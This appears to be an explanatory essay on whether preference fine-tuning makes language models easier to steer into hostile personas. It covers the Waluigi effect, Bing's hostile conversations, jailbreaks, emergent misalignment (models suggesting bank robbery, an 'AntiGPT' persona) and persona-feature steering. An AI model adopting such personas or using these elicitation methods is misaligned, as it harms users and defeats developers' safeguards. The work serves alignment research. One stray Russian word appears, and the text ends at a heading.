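# Does preference-based fine-tuning make a language model easier to steer into undesired personas?

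## What preference training changes, and what "easier to steer" could mean

Preference-based fine-tuning is a stage of training an AI assistant in which a language model learns from judgements that one answer is better than another. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use preference-based fine-tuning to make rude, false or harmful answers rare. Several writers have argued that, as a side effect, it makes a hostile or dishonest character easier to call up with the right prompt, even though that character appears less often in ordinary use. Others think the observations behind this claim have more mundane explanations. Understanding the dispute requires some idea of what the training does to a model's probabilities. "Easier" also has several meanings, and a model can become easier to steer in one sense but not in another.

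A persona here is a consistent character that a model's text expresses, such as a polite assistant or a hostile one. Steering means moving a model away from its default persona without retraining it, either with a prompt or by changing the network's internal activations.

### From predictor to assistant

Every assistant begins as a base model, a neural network that developers have trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because web pages contain both. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, puts it this way: "A base model does not answer you." A suitable prompt can partly fix this. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), a post by Marks, Lindsey and Olah on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describes an early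 method that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. This makes another helpful reply the most likely continuation without changing the network's weights.

Developers want something more reliable than that. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant in three steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which hired contractors wrote good answers to prompts and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The третий step was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The language model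 produced answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the result to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. In tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the rate of invented material was 21%, against 41% for GPT-3. GPT-3 is now outdated, but developers still use the same basic method.

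Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a judge prefers the first answer to the second is σ(r₁ − r₂). Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the first answer's reward is higher by 2, it is about 88%.

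*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and trains the language model directly to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

Current recipes combine these ingredients with others. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family, describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right. The models behind the benchmark *OLMo-Detect* (2026) were trained in the same order, with verifiable rewards for mathematics problems and for instructions that a rule can check. No such rule exists for tone or tact, and the recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) keeps a learned reward model for open-ended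 qualities of that kind.

Some developers have a language model label the preference pairs using a written rubric, in place of people. Anthropic has also written a constitution for its Claude models. Marks and colleagues describe it as partly an attempt to create a new archetype of AI assistant that training can draw out. A finished assistant has therefore gone through several kinds of training, and a difference between it and its base model may not come from the preference stage.

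### What the exact optimum does to an answer

The reinforcement-learning step has a standard objective. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref for the reference model, normally the one that came out of SFT. Training looks for the π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

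where D is the set of training prompts. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the reference, and λ sets the price of moving. (Many papers write β for λ.) Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what the penalty is for: without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. With it, the best policy has an exact form,

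$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\lambda)}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, and the exponentiated reward plays the part of the evidence.

The formula covers more than classic RLHF. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives it for verifiable rewards as well, since only the source of r differs. DPO rests on it too. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for r and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model. Z(x) cancels, because both answers share a prompt, and what remains is a loss that needs only the language model's own probabilities:

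$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

with y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, and the reference model gives the bad one 10% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the reward gap is 2, meaning judges would prefer the good answer 88% of the time, and that λ is 0.5. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for the other removes Z, and the odds shift toward the good answer by a factor of exp(2/0.5) = e⁴, or about 55. The new odds of the bad answer are 1 to 491, so its probability falls to about 0.2%. A heavier penalty shifts the odds less, and with λ at 2, the same gap leaves the bad answer near 4%. No finite reward gap brings it to zero. That would require a hard ban, which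 Korbak and colleagues describe as an alternative, where the target distribution multiplies the probability of every forbidden text by zero.

Z also determines which answers become more likely and which become less likely. The optimum multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/λ)/Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/λ) over the reference model's own answers. An answer becomes less likely if its exp(r/λ) is below that average. In the example, with rewards of 0 and 2, Z is about 49, so the bad answer's probability falls by a factor of about 49 and the good answer's rises by about 11%. If the training covered the prompt and the reward model scores the bad answer low, exact optimisation cannot make the bad answer more likely.

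The same arithmetic applies to a steering prompt, if the training covered it. If a user adds text that raises the reference model's probability of giving the bad answer from 10% to 90%, the optimal model with the same reward gap would give that answer about 14% of the time. So we would naively expect preference training to make a model harder to steer.

Anyone who claims that preference training backfires has to rely on something this picture leaves out. The easiest candidate is other prompts. The objective averages over the training prompts and does not determine what happens on a prompt unlike any of them, which a steering prompt may well be. The claim could also be about how quickly the odds change as prompt text accumulates, since a low starting point does not determine that rate. Or the problem could be the optimisation. Fan notes that PPO and similar algorithms work on approximations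 of the objective, and Korbak and colleagues mention a regularity in RLHF runs (reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence) that their Bayesian reading does not yet explain. A reward model that favours bad answers is a separate problem, because then the optimum itself is wrong and the fault shows without a steering prompt.

### One network, many characters

How training on some prompts affects behaviour on others is an empirical question, but a popular way to think about it comes from *Simulators* (2022), an essay published under the name janus. *Simulators* distinguishes the simulator, the trained predictor, from the simulacra, the characters in the text it produces. A network that has learned to predict text by people with every sort of aim can continue the speech of any of them. janus gives the name "prediction orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that a model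 whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives. The model need not share a character's aims, so it can write a villain's downfall as readily as the villain's plan.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, make this more precise with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up, and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, so it cannot have settled on one at the start. They argue that the model likewise holds a distribution over possible characters, which the dialogue narrows. They were writing mainly about base models, and they warn that when a user coaxes threats out of a chatbot, this shows that the network can support such a character, not that the character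 is the network's true self.

Marks and colleagues extend the idea to tuned models. Formally, *the persona selection model* starts from a distribution over personas produced by pretraining, which includes many hypotheses about what the assistant in a dialogue is like. Each training example is evidence that adds weight to the hypotheses on which the assistant would give that answer and takes weight from the others. The result is still a distribution, which the context at run time narrows further, so the theory does not imply one stable character in all conversations. One predicts a tuned model's behaviour by asking what the assistant character would do.

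The theory accounts for some odd results. Models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This makes sense if training selects characters, because a malicious character is more likely than a decent one to plant security holes. The effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, in which case writing it is no longer a sign of malice. Marks and colleagues also cite work on a direction in the network's activations that tracks how assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists in base models, before any assistant training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

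It is less clear how far to trust the theory, and its proponents say they are unsure how complete it is. Interpretability tools may find features left over from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would bias the internal evidence in the theory's favour. Automated searches have also found near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, and it is hard to see what such a string could reveal about anyone's character. Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to bugs that corrupt the simulation. That may be right, but explaining exceptions as bugs makes the theory harder to refute.

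The persona selection model has the same form as the formula for the optimum, prior times evidence, except that the weights attach to characters, so an update on one prompt spreads to others. On its own, this also predicts resistance: if training has cut the odds of a hostile character by a factor of 55, a prompt must supply 55 times as much evidence to restore them. For training to make the language model easier to steer instead, it must have some further effect. The best-known proposal, the "Waluigi effect", is that training a character also makes its opposite easier to elicit.

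### Three measures and a comparison

"Easier to steer" can refer to at least three quantities. The default rate is how often the undesired behaviour appears without steering. The elicitation threshold is how much prompt text it takes for the undesired persona to produce half of the answers. The gain per sentence is how much one more sentence in the undesired style raises the log-odds of that persona. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they are zero when the probability is 50%.

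A toy calculation shows how they interact. It assumes that every sentence adds the same amount, the gain, to the log-odds. The threshold is the distance from the starting log-odds to zero, divided by the gain. The default rates below come from the worked case above, and the gains are invented.

| Model | Default rate | Gain per sentence | Elicitation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 0.5 | 4.4 sentences |
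| Tuned, same gain | 0.2% | 0.5 | 12.4 sentences |
| Tuned, gain doubled | 0.2% | 1.0 | 6.2 sentences |
| Tuned, gain quadrupled | 0.2% | 2.0 | 3.1 sentences |

All three tuned models would look the same in a test without steering. When the gain doubles, each sentence has a larger effect, but the user still needs more text than before because the default rate has fallen. If the gain rises to more than about 2.8 times the original in this example, the tuned model takes less text to steer into the undesired persona, even though that persona is about fifty times rarer by default. Real models need not respond linearly.

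A higher gain can arise even at the exact optimum. Suppose the reward model penalises a hostile answer heavily in an ordinary chat, but the penalty shrinks as the prompt turns into a story that calls for a villain, and disappears after eight sentences. The tuned model in the example then rises from 0.2% to the reference model's level at the eighth sentence, which takes a gain of 1.0 per sentence instead of 0.5. Over those eight sentences, it is never more hostile than the reference model. So a steeper response alone is not evidence that the training has backfired. A lower threshold would be much stronger evidence.

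To measure any of this, we have to decide what counts as the undesired persona. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and averages the scores over the model's output. This is convenient, but an average of zero could mean that half the sentences are very bad and half are very good, or that all of them are neutral. Only in the first case has the undesired persona taken over half the output.

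"Easier" also requires a baseline. One possible baseline is the base model, but Wolf and colleagues concentrate on tuned models partly because pretrained ones are not aligned to begin with and take little effort to provoke. A tuned model could therefore be worryingly easy to steer and still be harder to steer than its own base model. Where the SFT model is available, it provides a more precise comparison because it isolates the effect of the preference stage.

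The other candidate for comparison is an unrelated persona in the same tuned model, such as a pirate or a Victorian clerk. This comparison is useful because a model that has become better at following instructions in general may take on any character with less prompting. Ouyang and colleagues found that their tuned models followed explicit constraints in a prompt more reliably than GPT-3 did, and handled kinds of instruction that were very rare in the training data. If the threshold falls as far for the pirate as for a hostile persona, the training has made the model easier to steer in general, and training against hostility in particular has had no special effect.

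The first question is whether preference-based fine-tuning lowers the elicitation threshold for an undesired persona, or raises the gain per sentence, compared with the same model before that training. The second is whether any such change is larger than the change for personas unrelated to the trained trait.

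## The claim that training a character brings its opposite within reach

Cleo Nardo named the Waluigi effect in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2023. Nardo claims that after developers train a language model to have a desirable property P, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite of P out of it. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which the hero Luigi has an evil counterpart called Waluigi. In the post, a "luigi" is a character that sincerely has P, and a "waluigi" is one that seems to have P but has the opposite property.

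Nardo also conjectures that waluigis are attractors, so that a long enough conversation falls into one and stays there. A further claim is that RLHF fails to remove waluigis and probably makes the problem worse. Either claim could be wrong even if the other is right. The attractor conjecture is about long conversations, even ones nobody is steering, while the original definition is about how much effort steering takes.

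The effect has since gained a stronger reputation than its original support justifies. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) builds a formal model of the effect and introduces it as an empirical phenomenon, but the first source it cites for this is the forum post, which relies on theoretical arguments and anecdotes about early chatbots.

### Why there would be an opposite at all

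Nardo starts from janus's picture of a language model as a simulator of many characters, and illustrates it with a prompt in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and Bob heartily agrees. A user then asks Bob a question. The answer depends on who Bob is, and the dialogue fits at least two characters. Bob may simply dislike croissants, or he may be the hero of a novel about a breakfast dictatorship, telling the authorities what they want to hear until he can join the resistance. The model's next words are a weighted mixture of what these two Bobs would say.

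The example shows how a stated trait can suggest its opposite, but it involves no training, since Bob's opinions are in the prompt. Extending the point to a trait that developers have trained into the network requires a further argument. Nardo offers three explanations but regards them as the same explanation in different words.

One argument for this claim is that rules appear in text beside their violations. If a forum bans a topic, people there have probably been discussing it. A model trained on such text learns to associate rules with violations, and applies that pattern to rules it has never seen. This seems right, but a forum that bans a topic may see more of it than a random forum does and still see less of it than the same forum would without the ban. Developers who train a model are in the position of the moderators who impose the ban, so the relevant comparison is with the same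 forum without it.

Another explanation is about the cost of specifying a character. Nardo describes a character as a list of traits, each with a number for its sign and strength: ChatGPT might be polite at +0.8 and deceitful at −0.2. Nearly all the information goes into defining the traits, since "polite" is a complicated concept and a sign is a single bit. Once training has located the luigi, flipping signs is all that remains. In symbols,

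$$K(\text{waluigi}\mid\text{luigi})\ll K(\text{waluigi})$$

where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the thing. Nardo suspects that the quantity that really matters is S(X) = −log₂ P(X), where P(X) is the probability the model itself gives to character X. A character with a probability of one in a thousand costs about ten bits.

The inequality ignores that training also makes the opposite character less likely. Suppose that defining a trait takes 20 bits and its sign takes one. Specifying a waluigi from nothing then takes 21 bits, and flipping an existing luigi takes one. But in the worked case above, preference training also cut the odds of the bad answer by a factor of about 55, which adds nearly six bits. The flip then takes about seven bits, still far below 21. Now suppose the trait is one the base model has already learned well,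 such as politeness, and defining it takes only three bits. Rudeness then took four bits before the training and takes about seven after it. So on its own terms, the argument works only for characters that took many bits to describe before the training. Rudeness isn't one of them, because it takes one word to describe and every base model has learned that word, but a full reversal of one company's carefully specified assistant might be.

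The remaining explanation comes from stories, which pair heroes with villains. In Nardo's example, *101 Dalmatians*, a reader who has met Roger and Anita, who are kind, love dogs and want a family, can more or less predict Cruella de Vil. So can a model trained on many novels. However, Cruella is a separate character, and her arrival does not make Anita cruel. For the effect to appear in a chatbot, the assistant has to turn out to have been the villain all along. That plot twist is familiar, but so is the villain who repents, and one commenter pointed out that authors can turn a good character bad or a bad one good.

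This also assumes that a trait has one opposite. The opposite of a cautious financial adviser could be a reckless adviser, a swindler, or somebody who refuses to discuss money. An experimenter who chooses among these after seeing the model's answers will find a waluigi nearly every time.

### The argument about RLHF, and Bing

Nardo's main argument about RLHF is that raters cannot tell a luigi from a waluigi pretending to be one. Both give polite answers while someone is scoring them, so both earn the same reward.

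Suppose we apply the formula for the optimum to characters, as Marks and colleagues do informally, so that training multiplies each character's weight by its exponentiated reward. The ratio between the weights of two characters with equal rewards then stays the same. As an invented example, suppose a model starts with 50% of its weight on a sincere assistant, 40% on an openly hostile one, and 10% on a hostile one that behaves well under observation. If training removes the openly hostile character completely, the sincere assistant has 83% and the hidden hostile one has 17%. The hidden character gains weight, as Nardo would expect, but the total weight on hostile characters falls from 50% to 17%.

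A commenter on the post had much the same idea but drew a more careful conclusion: selecting for helpfulness mostly produces more helpfulness, but it also favours harmful things that look harmless most of the time, so when harm does occur, it will be of an odd kind. I think this is the most defensible version of the claim, though it describes which bad characters survive training and gives little indication of how much text it takes to elicit one.

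Another commenter found the premise hard to follow. Nardo says the hidden character works diligently because it knows that people are watching, and the commenter couldn't tell what that would mean for one of many characters inside a network during training. The post also cites experiments by Perez and colleagues, in which models made some worrying statements more often with more RLHF, and a remark by janus that RLHF makes models more likely to fall into repetitive or stereotyped states. Nardo was unsure whether janus had observed the same phenomenon.

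Most of the observational evidence came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. In early 2023, users posted conversations in which it turned rude or rebellious, including one that began with a question about showings of the film *Avatar*. Nardo noted that the chatbot never seemed to turn friendly again, and took this as a sign that the model can enter the hostile state but not leave it. Nardo described successful jailbreaks of ChatGPT similarly, as prompts that remove the well-behaved character from the mixture and leave the other one.

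The Bing conversations are weak evidence about RLHF. Commenters suggested that Microsoft might just have fine-tuned the model badly, and some speculated at the time that it had received little or no RLHF. If so, the best-known waluigi came from a model that had little or none of the training supposed to produce waluigis. One person reported that ChatGPT returned to behaving well after a single bad reply, but this was not a rigorous test. The model's general ability to follow prompts is also a confound here.

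### Are opposite personas attractors?

The attractor conjecture rests on Nardo's argument that polite people are always polite, whereas rude people are sometimes rude and sometimes polite. A polite reply therefore fits both characters, while a single rude reply rules out the luigi for good. If there is some chance of a rude reply at every step, and no way back afterwards, the model seems bound to end up as the waluigi.

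Several commenters saw that this does not follow, and one of them gave a toy model. Let the luigi always output A, let the waluigi output A or B with equal probability, and give the two characters equal weight at the start. Each A is twice as likely from the luigi, so it halves the odds of the waluigi. After n A's in a row, the probability of the waluigi is

$$P(\text{waluigi}\mid A^n)=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-n}}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-n}}=\frac{1}{2^n+1}$$

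which is 1/33 after five. The next output is B half of the time if the character is the waluigi, and never otherwise.

| Outputs so far | Probability of the waluigi, if all were A | Chance that the next is B, if all were A | Chance that a B has appeared by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 25% |
| 5 | 1/33 | 1/66 | 48.4% |
| 10 | 1/1025 | 1/2050 | 49.95% |

There is always some chance that the next output is a B, but it shrinks so fast that the chance of ever seeing one never exceeds one half, the waluigi's initial weight. Sampling one output at a time and updating after each gives the same distribution over texts as tossing a coin at the start to pick a character and keeping it throughout.

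The asymmetry is real, but it causes no drift. At the first step, the model outputs A with probability 3/4, which lowers the waluigi's weight from 1/2 to 1/3, and B with probability 1/4, which raises it to 1. The average weight is still 1/2 because the frequent small losses cancel the rare large gain, and the same holds at every later step. So if training has cut the waluigi's initial weight to 0.2%, the chance that a B ever appears is also 0.2%, however long the conversation runs.

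Nardo accepted this in the comments and called the original argument "sloppy".

A weaker version of the claim still holds, because a language model can only process a limited amount of text at once. Another commenter calculated the odds for a context window of ten outputs. Ten A's reduce the probability of the waluigi to 1/1025, but it can't fall further because older outputs drop out of the window. The chance of a B therefore stays at 1 in 2,050 for each output, and eventually one appears. The commenter also assumed that a waluigi, once revealed, only ever outputs B, so the window then fills with B's and the luigi never returns.

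That extra assumption matters a great deal. If the revealed waluigi keeps choosing between A and B at random, it will eventually produce ten A's in a row. The B's will then have left the context window, and the model will be back in its earlier state. This takes 2,046 outputs on average, almost exactly as long as the wait for a B. Such a model would spend about half its time in each state, so neither is a trap.

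Lengthening the window from ten outputs to twenty also raises the average wait for the first B from about two thousand outputs to about two million. A waluigi that slips less often is harder to rule out. If it slips only once in a hundred outputs and the window holds a hundred, its probability never falls below about 27%, and we should expect to see it within a few hundred outputs. With a window of a thousand, the wait rises to over two million outputs. Longer context windows have therefore weakened even the surviving argument, except for characters that almost never give themselves away.

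Nardo agreed that a short context window favours characters that reveal themselves quickly. He also withdrew the claim that the transition is inevitable, because a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever. One reader thought waluigis appeared sooner than GPT-3's context window could explain. Another had never seen the transition happen and suspected that people were picking out the striking cases.

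### Does a trained trait behave like a stated one?

Other objections start from the difference between the toy model, which treats the network as a perfect reader of text, and training, which adjusts the network's weights. One commenter on the post saw little evidence that training on a property P makes its opposite easier to elicit, and thought ChatGPT seemed to show that fine-tuning makes models more robust. In a later reply, they argued that RLHF typically compares an answer that has more of P with one that has less and moves the model towards the first, so no gradient (the signal used to adjust the weights) points towards the opposite of P. They made an exception for red-teaming, where testers deliberately provoke bad answers and developers train on the results.

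This agrees with the exact optimum for prompts like those in training, but it is less conclusive for unfamiliar ones. As a remedy, the commenter also proposed that Nardo write down predictions and then test base and tuned models blind.

A second objection is that a trained trait differs from a rule in a prompt. Nardo argues that a prompt cannot establish its own truth. Describing a character as having an IQ of 9,000 makes the answers worse, because such descriptions usually appear in bad fiction. Adding that the story is completely true does not help, because the model interprets that assurance as more text. A commenter replied that this holds for raw language models, but that a training signal is not part of the text. With enough training, a network will output "The cat sat on the mat" every time, whatever genre the text suggests. This makes the croissant example much weaker, since training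 a model to dislike croissants is different from telling it a story about someone who dislikes them.

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model blurs this distinction somewhat, because it treats a training example as evidence about the assistant, much as a line of dialogue is evidence about its speaker. Suspiciously good behavior could then be evidence that the assistant is hiding something. But thousands of good answers would favor a hidden villain over a decent assistant only if the villain explained them better, and it explains them at best equally well.

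In the theory, the effect depends on the model faithfully simulating human storytelling. People on the forum had been saying for some time that RLHF stops models from doing this. One commenter observed that if they were right, RLHF should weaken the effect.

The last objection is a prediction by one commenter on the post. In early 2023 there was little text about conversations with helpful AI assistants, so a model prompted to play one had to extrapolate, and it drew on fiction. The commenter expected most of the problem to go away if developers trained on text in which the assistant never turns into its opposite, or recovers after a small slip. The model would then learn that assistants are their own kind of thing and don't follow the usual dramatic conventions.

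### What fine-tuning on bad behaviour shows

Controlled experiments since then have mostly studied emergent misalignment, in which the models trained on insecure code became malicious outside coding too. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure answers to 6,000 requests for Python code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to advice. For each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malice towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

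Training GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on the correct answers did not cause broad misalignment.

Nardo's claim is that training for a good trait makes the bad one easier to elicit, but here the researchers trained for the bad trait directly. The result is therefore not an example of the Waluigi effect, even though a helpful assistant became something like its opposite. Most of the experiments also used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, and the objection about gradients does not apply, because every gradient pushes the model towards the bad answer. The models trained on correct advice are a closer test of Nardo's claim. They did not become misaligned, but Wang and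 colleagues measured only how often they misbehaved by default and did not try to steer them.

In a more informative comparison from the same work, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, with refusals filtered out of its training data. If safety training made a model easier to misalign, the ordinary GPT-4o should have become more misaligned than the helpful-only one. Under supervised fine-tuning, the two became about equally misaligned.

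The researchers also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The helpful-only models, which had no safety training, became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones, the reverse of what the Waluigi effect would suggest. In fields where the helpful-only o3-mini still refused requests, it was also often easier to jailbreak than the original. The comparison tests whether safety training makes a model easier to misalign, and in these experiments it either made no difference or made misalignment harder to induce. It doesn't cleanly test preference training, because OpenAI had also trained the helpful-only GPT-4o against a reward model.

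Other results from the same experiments fit Nardo's picture better. Rewards were enough to make o3-mini broadly misaligned, although a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues infer that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. This is close to the argument that flipping a sign takes little extra information. In their written reasoning, some of the retrained models named the character they were playing, and one of the names was "AntiGPT".

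To look for such a representation, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activations into many separate features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one seemed to represent a toxic persona. Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model suppressed them. So the network contains something like a trait that can be increased or decreased. But they had trained the autoencoder on activations from pretraining text, on the hypothesis that the important representations form at that stage, and a persona that existed before the assistant was trained cannot be a by-product of that training.

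Later work supports the early origin. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined four open-weight models and found that misalignment fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in aligned models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona before any misaligned model exists, and compares it with random directions as a control. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would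 be afterwards. This worked with either the pretrained model or the version trained to follow instructions.

These results are good evidence for one part of Nardo's story, that models learn villains from human writing and can be made to play them. They give no support to the part about pairs, because they don't require the villain to be the assistant's opposite or to have become easier to elicit as a result of the assistant becoming more virtuous.

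Emergent misalignment also occurs less reliably than early results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently across repeated runs in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) nevertheless describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. It treats the cause as an open question, with candidates including a persona already in the network, intentions implied by the training data, and properties of the training process.

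The misalignment is also easy to reverse. After a model had been fine-tuned on insecure code, Wang and colleagues found that further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment completely.

### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

If villains in the training text cause the problem, changing the text should change the model. Some readers of Nardo's post asked whether developers could leave out the fiction. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) later ran an experiment of this kind in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the material about AI.

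The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, ranging from news articles to science fiction, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. These documents made up about 1% of the total, and the AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in one group of scenarios but not the other, so the researchers could test whether any effect would generalise.

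| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI material filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model's results support the idea that ordinary writing about AI pushes models towards bad behaviour. But stories of well-behaved AI helped far more than filtering did, as the commenter who wanted more text about good assistants had predicted.

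The documents also explained why the AI had avoided the other option, so the ones about aligned AI repeatedly mentioned the misaligned choice next to the aligned one. The model's misaligned choices still fell by a factor of five or more, so placing a rule beside its violation was not enough to produce the violation. The model seems to have learned what the AI in the documents did, and the mention of what it might have done instead did little harm.

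Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on stories of aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The first model's rate had risen slightly during fine-tuning and DPO. The researchers attribute this rise to a mismatch in the data, because the safety examples dealt mostly with toxicity and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and seeking power. The rise could also be read as a small waluigi effect, but the same training lowered the rate in the models that had started out worse.

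The model first trained on extra stories of misaligned AI started out as the worst of the four, but after fine-tuning it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text, with or without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more of a bad behaviour early on may make it easier for later training to target, although they found that adding such stories in other ways did leave a lasting increase in misalignment. If they are right, early training on a bad character can help a model move away from it later, at least when nobody is prompting it to go back.

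## The mixture model: a rarer persona that each sentence reveals faster

The two-character calculation that refuted Nardo's attractor argument also shows how much text it takes to bring out a character that is rare by default. Wolf and colleagues worked this out in a general form. In their model, the amount of text depends on how rare the character is and how clearly each sentence reveals it. Preference training might make a hostile character rarer but also easier to recognise from each sentence. If it becomes recognisable enough, a user needs less text to bring it out than before the training.

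### How a prompt shifts the weights

Wolf and colleagues write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

where P₋ is a component that behaves badly, P₊ is everything else, and α is the prior weight of the bad component. They motivate this with the training data, which come from many sources, each with its own distribution. Sorting the sources by behaviour leaves two groups, and α is the share of the bad group.

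The shares apply to whole texts, so a single component generates each text from start to finish, as in the earlier two-character example. Earlier sentences are therefore evidence about which component is generating the text. If the model instead drew each sentence independently, with a 1% chance of a bad one, no prompt could change that chance.

Suppose the prompt consists of sentences s₁ to sₙ, and write αₙ for the weight of the bad component after all of them. Bayes' rule gives

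$$\log\frac{\alpha_n}{1-\alpha_n}=\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P_-(s_i\mid s_1\ldots s_{i-1})}{P_+(s_i\mid s_1\ldots s_{i-1})}$$

Each sentence adds its log-likelihood ratio to the log-odds. A sentence ten times as likely under P₋ as under P₊ adds log 10, or about 2.3, and one equally likely under both adds nothing.

If the sentences come from P₋ itself, the average of each added term is the KL divergence between the two components' next-sentence distributions. This is what the distinguishability β measures. Wolf and colleagues define β as a floor, which the average must exceed after every possible prompt. If the average is exactly β at each step, the expected log-odds after n sentences are log(α/(1−α)) + nβ. They reach zero, where the two components have equal weight, at

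$$n_{1/2}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\approx\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\beta}$$

So for this kind of text, β is the gain per sentence from the earlier toy calculation, and the crossing point is the elicitation threshold. A prior weight of 0.2% and a β of 1 give a threshold of 6.2 sentences, as before.

The logarithm limits how much protection rarity provides. Cutting α by a factor of a thousand adds 6.9 to log(1/α). The user then needs about seven more sentences if β is 1, but less than one more if β is 10.

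### What Theorem 1 guarantees

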